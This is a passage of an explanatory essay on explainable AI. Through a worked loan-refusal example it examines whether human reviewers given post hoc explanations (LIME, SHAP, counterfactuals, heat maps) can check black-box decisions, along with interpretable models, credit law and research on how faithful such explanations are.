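# Explainable AI and the limits of human review of black-box decisions

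## The question and the terms it needs

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that studies ways to understand why an AI system produced a given output. The first AI programs followed explicit logical rules and could print the chain of inferences behind a conclusion, as Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. In machine learning, programmers instead supply a large set of examples, and an algorithm extracts the statistical relationships that best predict the outcome. The resulting model can be very accurate even when no one, including its builders, can say why it gave a particular answer.

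Banks, welfare offices, hospitals and armed forces now use such models in decisions about people. A common safeguard is to have a person review the model's output, along with an explanation of it, before it takes effect. Whether this works depends on several separate claims about models, explanations and the people who read them. A small invented case is enough to distinguish these claims.

### A refused loan

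A woman applies to a bank for a loan. A model gives her application a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means she is more likely to repay. The bank's pass mark is 0.50 and she scores 0.20. Before the bank replies to her, an employee must confirm or overturn the refusal. He has her application, the score and perhaps a few lines explaining the score.

The applicant is the *affected person*, the one the bank is making a decision about. The employee is the *reviewer*, someone who checks an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. An employee whose software only lets him confirm the output is therefore not a reviewer.

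The model is a *black box* if people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. One possible reason is secrecy. The bank may have bought the model from a company that guards its workings as a trade secret, and disclosure would fix that. The other is complexity, which disclosure does not fix, because the bank's own engineers may have every number in the model in front of them and still not understand how it works. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call this inscrutability and tie it to a practical test of whether a person can work out in their head what the model would do with a given set of inputs. The test is easier to pass when the score changes at a steady rate as an input changes, always moves in the same direction, never jumps, and depends on few inputs.

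Credit scoring failed that test long before machine learning. Selbst and Barocas take an example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who in 1980 described a real scoring system that gave points for time at the present address:

| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 again |

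Any clerk could look up a line in that table, but few could predict a total from a dozen inputs of the same kind. The table also shows a separate problem, which Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitiveness. A person can read the rule exactly and still not know why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who has stayed two years, or whether the rule is a good one.

Here, an *explanation* is an account of why a system produced its output, in terms the reader can follow. It may cover a single outcome (short employment and existing debts lowered this applicant's score) or the logic of the whole system (how the model weighs employment and debt in general). *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls accounts that point to the features that mattered in one decision "feature-highlighting explanations". Engineers have many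 techniques for producing such explanations.

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly states what produced the model's output, and *plausible* if it sounds right. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is plausible for almost any refused applicant, but it is faithful only if income lowered that applicant's score.

A faithful explanation can still be nearly useless. Taylor imagined a scoring system with eight features and a loan applicant who falls one point short. A better value on any of the eight would have got the applicant the loan, so a lender could truthfully list all eight as principal reasons, and the applicant would still not know which one to work on.

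*Deliberation* means weighing reasons before deciding. The employee deliberates if he asks whether the 0.20 or, say, a new employment contract in the file should count for more. If he presses "confirm" because 0.20 is less than 0.50, he isn't deliberating, but the bank's records will look the same.

*Accountability* covers two duties, and one can be met without the other. Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to those entitled to ask for them, and liability is the duty to pay or to accept punishment. The bank owes the applicant reasons for refusing her, and if the refusal was unlawful, it may also owe her money. It could pay her a settlement without giving a reason.

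### Three moments of review

The employee in the case receives the model's score as *advice* before he decides. An *appeal* begins when the applicant objects to a refusal and somebody at the bank reopens the file. In an *audit*, a reviewer looks for patterns across many decisions, perhaps a year's worth.

What makes an explanation useful depends on when it is used. For advice, it must be short enough to read between files. On appeal, it must give the applicant something she can contest, such as an income figure that the bank recorded wrongly. For an audit, explanations of single decisions are of little use. Selbst and Barocas point out that a refused applicant sees only her own outcome. She cannot see how often the lender refuses people of her race or sex, so the notice gives her no basis for claiming that the system harms one group more than others. An employee looking at a single file has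 the same problem. Even accurate notices help little, because a lender whose model relies on a stand-in for race can truthfully name that feature as the reason for a refusal.

Turek draws a similar distinction in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from DARPA, the US military research agency. Some explanations help a user decide, some justify actions already taken, and policymakers and regulators need to know whether patterns of decisions are defensible. We should therefore be careful when applying evidence about one moment to another. For example, an experiment in which people accept or reject a model's advice in under a minute is weak evidence about an appeal officer who has a week to review a case and can phone people for more information.

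### The argument in five premises

People who favour review with an explanation in hand seldom write the argument out. In full it needs at least these premises:

1. Someone can give a faithful explanation of the model's output.
2. With that explanation, reviewers separate right outputs from wrong ones better than they would without it.
3. Reviewers have the attention, the time and the authority to use it.
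4. A decision-maker who gives no such explanation wrongs the affected person.
5. Without such an explanation, nobody is answerable for the decision.

The conclusion is that when a black box helps decide something important about a person, a human reviewer with an explanation should check its output.

Premise 2 requires explanations to help reviewers tell wrong decisions from right ones, not just catch more errors. Suppose the model refuses 100 applicants, 10 of whom would have repaid. An employee who sees only the scores overturns 5 of the 10 mistaken refusals and 9 of the 90 sound ones. If explanations lead him to overturn 8 of the 10 and still only 9 of the 90, premise 2 holds. If he instead overturns 8 of the 10 and 45 of the 90, he has caught three more errors but made 36 new ones, because the explanations have only made him more suspicious. Researchers call accepting a wrong output *overreliance*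 and rejecting a right one *underreliance*, and premise 2 fails if explanations merely trade one for the other.

Premises 1 to 3 concern results, and all three must hold for an explanation to help the applicant. If the explanation is false, or the employee cannot use it, or he has only forty seconds per file, an applicant who would have repaid is still refused. Gunning and Aha describe all three as the aim of DARPA's programme. A user who receives an explanation should know when the system will succeed or fail, when to trust it and why it erred. They also describe experiments to test this, which compare users who get full, partial or no explanations with a control group using an ordinary system that cannot produce explanations. According to Turek's summary of the programme's user studies, which had 12,700 participants, explanations improved performance only where the task was hard enough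 for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

Premises 4 and 5 are moral claims, so no experiment on error rates could refute them. The bank might owe the applicant an explanation even if explanations never changed an outcome. But both premises depend on premise 1 more than their defenders tend to notice. If nobody can explain the model faithfully, premise 4 supports keeping the model out of lending altogether rather than human review of its decisions. Someone who cares only about the number of wrong decisions can drop premises 4 and 5, and can also drop the explanations if they turn out not to help reviewers.

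All five rest on an assumption, usually unstated, that human deciders can explain themselves. If a loan officer had refused the applicant in person, she could have asked him why, and we suppose he could have told her. An unexplained decision by a machine then seems to take away something she used to have. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, denies that people have this insight into their own decisions. Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The black box problem revisited*, split the complaint about black boxes into four: the systems are opaque, they are strange to us, their outputs surprise us, and they offer no justification. They go further than Kovite and argue that opacity is not a genuine problem, since a judge's mind is more opaque than any algorithm. With an algorithm, they say, we at least know the mechanism, which is a search for patterns in data.

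That may be so, but it does not help the employee much. He has to confirm or overturn a particular output, and by their own account we do not know which pattern lay behind it. The assumption also matters because the reviewer is a human decider too, and if he cannot say accurately why he let the refusal stand, the bank is using one black box to check another.

### Where the demand came from

The duty to explain a score began about fifty years ago with consumer credit in the United States. Congress regulated credit reports in 1970 and banned discrimination in lending in 1974. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* entitled every refused applicant to a statement of the "specific reasons" and made lenders who broke the law liable for damages. Selbst and Barocas list three purposes of these notices: to tell people that a lender had decided against them, to teach them how to do better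 next time, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds. Under Regulation B, which implements the statute, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so the bank in our case could not simply write "0.20, pass mark 0.50". The regulation's sample form offers 24 ready-made reasons, including "length of employment" and "no credit file".

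In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, reminded lenders that the duty to give a statement of reasons holds even when they use a model they do not understand. The CFPB withdrew a number of its guidance documents in 2025, so the reminder is better read as history than as current guidance, but the duty rests on the statute and on Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three changes to that regulation, in force since July 2026, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One change removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rule through unequal results it did not intend. Lenders therefore have one less legal reason to audit their models for such results.

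DARPA had a different reader in mind when it launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. The programme aimed to build systems that could explain their rationale to users, convey their strengths and weaknesses, and let users anticipate their behaviour. Gunning and Aha's typical users are an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue and an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a route, but they do not include the person under surveillance. Premises 1 to 3 come largely from this tradition, and premises 4 and 5 are closer to credit law, where the explanation goes to the person the lender turned down.

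The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people a claim to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement.

Large language models, which generate text in reply to text, make this more pressing in 2026. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas could take some comfort that credit models mostly used features experts had chosen by hand, such as length of employment. They also thought the duty to give reasons had probably kept lenders away from very complex models. With a language model, experts don't have to choose the features. A bank can give it the whole loan file, including letters and statements, and get back a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons.

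The older scoring model gave no reasons unless somebody built a method to extract them, so everyone could see that premise 1 still needed work. A language model gives a fluent explanation immediately. It generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that the explanation describes what produced the recommendation. The employee cannot tell from the wording alone whether it does.

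## How an AI decision is explained

If the bank's model is a black box, the few lines of explanation in the loan file come from a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the score that a separate method produces after the model has computed it. The bank's staff can read the reasons directly from the model if it is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output.

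Post hoc methods answer different questions, and a reader can easily take the answer to one for the answer to another. Some arithmetic makes the differences visible. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that only two features of the application matter, the applicant's low income and her arrears (missed payments on an earlier debt). The bank can run the model with her real values for some features and average over other applicants for the rest:

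| What the bank uses from her file | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor arrears | 0.60 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Arrears only | 0.45 |
| Income and arrears | 0.20 |

Low income alone lowers the average score by 0.10 and arrears alone lower it by 0.15, but together they lower it by 0.40, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects. Any method that gives each feature a single number has to assign that extra 0.15 to one of the features or split it between them.

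### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works on any model that the bank can run, even one whose insides are secret:

1. Make many altered copies of the application by switching some of its features off.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
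3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the real application.
4. Fit a simple linear model (a weighted sum of a few features) to the scores, so that the closest copies count most.
5. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

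Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ the real application, $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ the list of features left on in that copy. $D$ measures how far the copy is from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, $\Omega$, keeps the explanation short, which Ribeiro and colleagues do by capping the number of features it may contain.

With two features, there are only four possible copies, shown in the four rows of the table. Suppose each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight. The best fit then gives income a coefficient of -0.20 and arrears -0.25, so the employee reads that both lowered the applicant's score, arrears more than income. The linear model puts her score at about 0.217, slightly above the true 0.20, because no weighted sum fits all four rows. If each switched-off feature instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients become -0.24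 and -0.29. The applicant and the bank's model are the same in both cases, and the coefficients differ only because of the size of the neighbourhood, which somebody has to choose.

LIME therefore shows the employee how the score responds to each feature close to this application. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object that this is a rationalisation of the decision, since another applicant would get different coefficients from the same bank. The coefficients differ because a linear model that fits the bank's model near one applicant may not fit it near another. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the bank's model is highly non-linear even near the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the employee the result, which would at least indicate when to ignore the coefficients.

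The most persuasive example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is closer to auditing a model than to advising a reviewer on a single case. A classifier trained to sort online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% right on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem, but a developer who saw a handful of explanations would know not to trust the classifier on new material.

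### SHAP: dividing up the difference from the average

The LIME coefficients in the loan case did not quite add up to the applicant's score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a method whose contributions do add up to the score. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it.

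Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi that costs 20 dollars. If Alice calls it, her ride costs 10 dollars and Bob adds 10. If Bob calls it, his ride costs 15 and Alice adds 5, because she has the better customer rating. The rule averages each person's amount over the two orders, so Alice should pay 7.50 and Bob 12.50.

SHAP treats features as the passengers and the score as the fare. The contribution of feature $i$ is

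$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average score when the bank knows only the features in $S$. The square bracket is the change in the score when the bank learns feature $i$ as well. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which the features in $S$ come before $i$ and the rest come after. With two features, every fraction is one half:

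- Income: ½ × (0.50 - 0.60) + ½ × (0.20 - 0.45) = -0.175
- Arrears: ½ × (0.45 - 0.60) + ½ × (0.20 - 0.50) = -0.225

The two contributions add up to -0.40, which is the fall from the average of 0.60 to her 0.20. SHAP splits the extra 0.15 equally, giving 0.075 to each feature.

SHAP divides the gap between her score and the average among the features. It doesn't tell the employee what would happen if one feature were different, although he could easily read the numbers that way. The table shows that when the bank leaves her arrears out and averages over other applicants, the model gives 0.50, which is a pass. If the employee just removed the -0.225 for arrears from her score, he would get 0.425 and might conclude that she would still have failed.

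Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley formula is the only way of assigning additive contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes $v$ as given, and so leaves open what it means for a feature to be unknown.

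That choice can change the main reason for a refusal. To get the 0.50 for "income only", the bank averaged over the arrears of all applicants. It could have averaged only over applicants with an income like hers, who may miss payments more often. If this gave 0.40 and the other three figures stayed the same, income would contribute -0.225 and arrears -0.175. The total would still be -0.40, but income would replace arrears as the main reason. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging over similar applicants and offer the average over everyone as a simplifying approximation.

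The exact calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so software estimates the contributions from a sample of them. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimation methods uses LIME's regression but changes the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

### Counterfactuals: what would have got her the loan

The applicant probably cares less about how the 0.40 is divided up than about what she could change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose giving her a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the inputs that would have led to a different score, with everything else held constant. Ideally it is the smallest such change. In their example, a person was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000.

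To find one, the bank leaves the model as it is and searches for an altered application $x'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The target $y'$ is the score she needs, here 0.50. The squared term penalises an altered application whose score misses the target, and $d$ penalises distance from the real one. The software raises $\lambda$ step by step until the score is close enough to 0.50. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature usually varies:

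$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between an applicant's value and the middle value. This measure tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose our applicant earns £30,000 and has £6,000 of card debt, and the typical gaps are £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. Either of two changes would bring her to 0.50. Earning £15,000 more has a distance of 1.5, and repaying £4,000 of the debt has a distance of 2. The software reports the income change because its distance is smaller, although she might repay the debt within a year and has no prospect of a 50% rise.

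The distance measure can also matter a great deal in practice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a simple distance measure produced an absurd answer, a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. The measure above kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

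Proponents of counterfactual explanations accept that many different changes could have reversed a decision, and they recommend telling people about several, chosen with regard to what they can change. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that this is enough. The most useful explanation for a loan applicant describes the change she would find easiest, but the bank does not know which change that is. She may not know either until she has tried, for example, to get a pay rise.

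The method also changes each feature as if it were independent of the others, even though a new job might raise her income and reset her length of employment to zero. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification partly by noting that it does little harm when the counterfactual is used to check the file for mistakes. If the bank recorded her income as £30,000 and she earns £45,000, the counterfactual shows her that the error decided the case, which she can use in an appeal.

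A counterfactual explanation can also expose discrimination. For both Black students in the law school example, the recommended counterfactual included changing their race to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect, because it covers only some of the inputs on which the decision depends.

### Heat maps and written reasons

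Counterfactuals work badly for photographs because the same kind of search finds pixel changes that flip the model's answer but that a person can barely see. Developers more often use a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the image that mattered most. LIME can produce one by dividing the picture into patches and greying them out.

A heat map shows which pixels are relevant, which is sometimes all a reviewer needs. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that was using the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine. A bright patch over the word would reveal this. But a map doesn't show how the network used those pixels. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other showing the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Developers who show only the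 map for the correct label hide this problem.

LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search run the model on altered inputs, so their results depend on how its output actually changes. A language model's written reasons are a different kind of evidence, because producing them involves no such runs. If the stated reason is the arrears, the employee could test it himself by removing them from the file and running the model again. If the model still recommends refusal, the refusal did not depend on the arrears. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can state the principal factors behind a large language model's output.

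### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that the bank should not rely on explanations of a black box for high-stakes decisions. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be a copy of it, and the bank could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, so nobody can trust it for a particular person.

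This counts most against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues offer LIME's coefficients only for cases close to one applicant's, and a counterfactual concerns a single altered application, which the bank can check by running it through the model. Rudin also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. For example, the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's model included race as an input, and the organisation concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

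An interpretable model avoids the mismatch because the explanation is the calculation. She gives an example for lending, a model that refuses a loan if any of these is true:

- the credit history is too short and contains at least one bad past account
- there are at least four bad past accounts
- there is at least one recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments

A real model might have hundreds of such lines, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies to her, because that line is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her file.

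Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate for data that come in columns with a clear meaning, such as age or number of debts. On records from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

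The fact that three rules did as well as COMPAS tells us little about neural networks, because COMPAS is a secret questionnaire and not a product of machine learning. Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her evidence from credit is more relevant. In 2018 the US scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on FICO's data.

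She also suggests why this might happen often. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are about equally accurate, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a conjecture, and even where a simple model exists, finding it can be very hard computationally.

Interpretable models would especially help reviewers account for facts that aren't in the data. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who can see the whole model knows to consider the seriousness separately. Similarly, the loan officer with a new employment contract in the file can't tell how far it should move the 0.20 unless he knows how that figure already reflects the applicant's employment. Long lists of inputs also make typing errors more likely. If clerks make a mistake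 in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

Rudin admits that building interpretable models takes more expertise and more of analysts' time, and that a company can hardly charge for each use of a model that consists of three published rules. She therefore suggests that governments ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would have been.

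Babic and colleagues welcome interpretable models where people can build them, but reply that building them is hard for text and images and that an equally good simple model may not exist. For images, Rudin offers a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts from its training data. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The comparisons that explain the label are part of the calculation that produces it, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see that it matched two heads without seeing why.

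Rudin's case is strongest for data such as income, debts and length of employment, and a lender that scores them with a black box should have to show what it gains by doing so. If our bank gives whole letters and statements to a language model, her evidence does not cover that use.

### Germany's twelve-factor credit score

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has moved towards an interpretable model on a national scale. It is a private company with data on more than 68 million people. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new scoring method, as described by Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Two judgments of the EU's highest court had added to the pressure for transparency. The full text of the article on Mondaq, a legal news site, explains that the old score drew on about 250 attributes, while the new one adds up points for 12 factors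 to a total between 0 and 999. The points for missed payments work like this:

| Record of missed payments | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 264 |
| Settled just now | 100 |
| Settled a year ago | 135 |
| Settled two years ago | 152 |

If a missed payment is still unresolved, SCHUFA calculates no score. Someone who settled a missed payment a year ago can see, without LIME or SHAP, that the deduction from her score is 129 points now and will fall to 112 in another year. How far the reform supports Rudin depends on whether the 12 factors predict default as well as the 250 attributes did.

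People have still complained about the new score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that advice centres recorded between March and May. One person, whose score depended partly on the age of their home address, asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Taylor's 1980 table of points for time at the present address was nonintuitive in the same way. A 22-year-old objected that his short housing and contract histories counted against him, although SCHUFA does not use age as a criterion, according to the consumer finance site Biallo (2026). Others asked SCHUFA about their own scores and received only general information. vzbv selected striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are.

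Publishing the points helps only if lenders use the new score. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores now receive the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to receive it by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch. For now, an applicant who adds up her points may be checking a score that her bank doesn't use.

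## Whether explanations are true of the model

SCHUFA calculates its score by adding up the points in its new table, so the table cannot misdescribe the score. LIME coefficients, heat maps and a language model's written reasons can be wrong about the model. Premise 1 holds only if these explanations are faithful, and the fact that they sound right is no evidence that they are.

With a black box, nobody has the correct list of reasons to compare an explanation with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly.

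### Removing the cited factor

The most common test is to remove or change the factor cited in the explanation and see whether the output changes. Our applicant scored 0.20. The score rises to 0.50 when the bank averages over other people's arrears and to 0.45 when it averages over other people's incomes, so an explanation that gives arrears as the main reason passes. With more features, testers remove them one at a time in order of their ranking in the explanation, and prefer the explanation whose ranking changes the output fastest.

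However, removing a feature means replacing its value with another. If the bank replaces her arrears using only applicants with incomes like hers, the score becomes 0.40. Removing arrears then changes the score by 0.20 and removing income changes it by 0.25, so an explanation that names income as the main reason passes instead. The same choice also reversed the order of the SHAP contributions. The test therefore favours explanations based on the same assumption about missing values as the test itself.

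This problem is worse with photographs, because a picture with a black square in it is unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may change because the picture is strange rather than because the square hid something important. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods depended on what replaced the missing pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests of this kind often do poorly at telling real explanation methods from randomly generated maps. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a plainly wrong heat map, called Fake-CAM, that can outscore the leading methods.

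Testers can instead retrain the model without the feature, which avoids strange inputs. But they need full access to the model, and the retrained model is not the one used to refuse the applicant.

Loan files are easier to test than photographs because a file with the arrears removed is still an ordinary file. The bank can say with confidence what its model would have returned for that file, but it has less basis for claiming that the whole explanation is faithful to the model.

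### A straight line against a curve

An explanation can be right about the effects of small changes to a model's input and wrong about the effects of larger ones. LIME's linear model has this weakness because, as Babic and colleagues point out, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

Suppose a model lends to anyone whose income, in thousands of pounds, is at least $20+d^2/5$, where $d$ is debt in thousands. An applicant with £10,000 of debt needs an income of £40,000. Near that level of debt, the best straight-line approximation to the rule adds £4,000 of required income for every extra £1,000 of debt.

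| Debt | Income the model requires | Income the straight line implies |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £20,000 | £0 |
| £5,000 | £25,000 | £20,000 |
| £9,000 | £36,200 | £36,000 |
| £10,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| £11,000 | £44,200 | £44,000 |
| £15,000 | £65,000 | £60,000 |

If her debt changes by up to £1,000, the line is off by no more than £200. If she borrows another £5,000 and raises her income to the £60,000 the line implies, she is still £5,000 short of what the model requires. The coefficients are the same in both cases, and she cannot tell from them where they stop applying.

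### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into this. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

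The researchers then compared six methods on models trained on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the share of top features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or the same sign. Agreement was lower on German loan applications, which have 20 features, than on COMPAS records, which have seven. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

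Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Disagreement between two explanations does not prove that either is false. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share their settings, including what they put in place of a missing feature. In our loan case, LIME gave income -0.20 and SHAP gave it -0.175, and both figures were correct because the methods measured different things.

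That defence is sound, but the employee gets a list of reasons without being told which question it answers. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) shows how much the choice of question can matter in lending. Across a credit-risk dataset, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The system passed only the top four features to a language model, which wrote the explanation, so an explanation based on SHAP's list would never mention home ownership. Averaging the two lists does not help, since the result would answer neither question.

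Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with age bands while holding the classifier fixed. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but the SHAP contribution of age changed a great deal for between 45% and 94% of people whose class stayed the same. The ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three were the same. A lender could therefore trust the order of SHAP's reasons more than the numbers beside them, at least for this kind of change, which is encouraging for lenders who report only their main reasons.

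Explanations can also disagree because of the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of pairs, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. For one defendant whom two models rated high-risk, a tree-based model ranked prior convictions first and a linear model ranked age first. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that retraining a model from a different random starting point can have a similar effect when features are correlated. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income can each come out as the top reason about half the time. The paper proposes averaging over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated.

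Both papers are preprints, and Caraker and colleagues misdescribe at least one earlier theorem. Their main point is still plausible, because a model can use one correlated feature in place of another. Explanations that differ for this reason can each be true of their own model. But the applicant learns only why this model refused her, and the bank could as easily have used another that would have refused her for a different reason.

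*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company that wants a flattering explanation can usually find one that the affected person cannot contest, because so many choices of method and setting are defensible.

### Heat maps of untrained networks

Some heat maps barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of them. A map that reflects what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

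Maps made with Gradients and GradCAM changed when the numbers in the network were randomized, but Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same picture even when every number was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. People had found these maps convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird".

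Integrated Gradients compares the image with a blank one. After the researchers had randomised many layers, the bird was still visible in the map, but the positive and negative signs were scrambled, so the map no longer showed which parts counted for the label and which against. Someone looking only at the map's brightness would have missed this.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in reply that the results depend on the images used. In images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those for a random network, so it passed. Failing the check on one set of images therefore does not show that a method is unreliable on all images. Even when a method passes, the result shows only that its maps depend on the model in some way, not that they explain it correctly.

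In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to a newer tool, sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into components that people can label. In many settings, the usual quality scores were about as high for random models as for trained ones. High scores alone therefore don't prove that a component plays a part in what the model has learned.

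### What a list of contributions leaves open

Better software might fix some of these failures, but mathematical results suggest that others come from the form of the explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that have two properties. The features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. If the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own effect.

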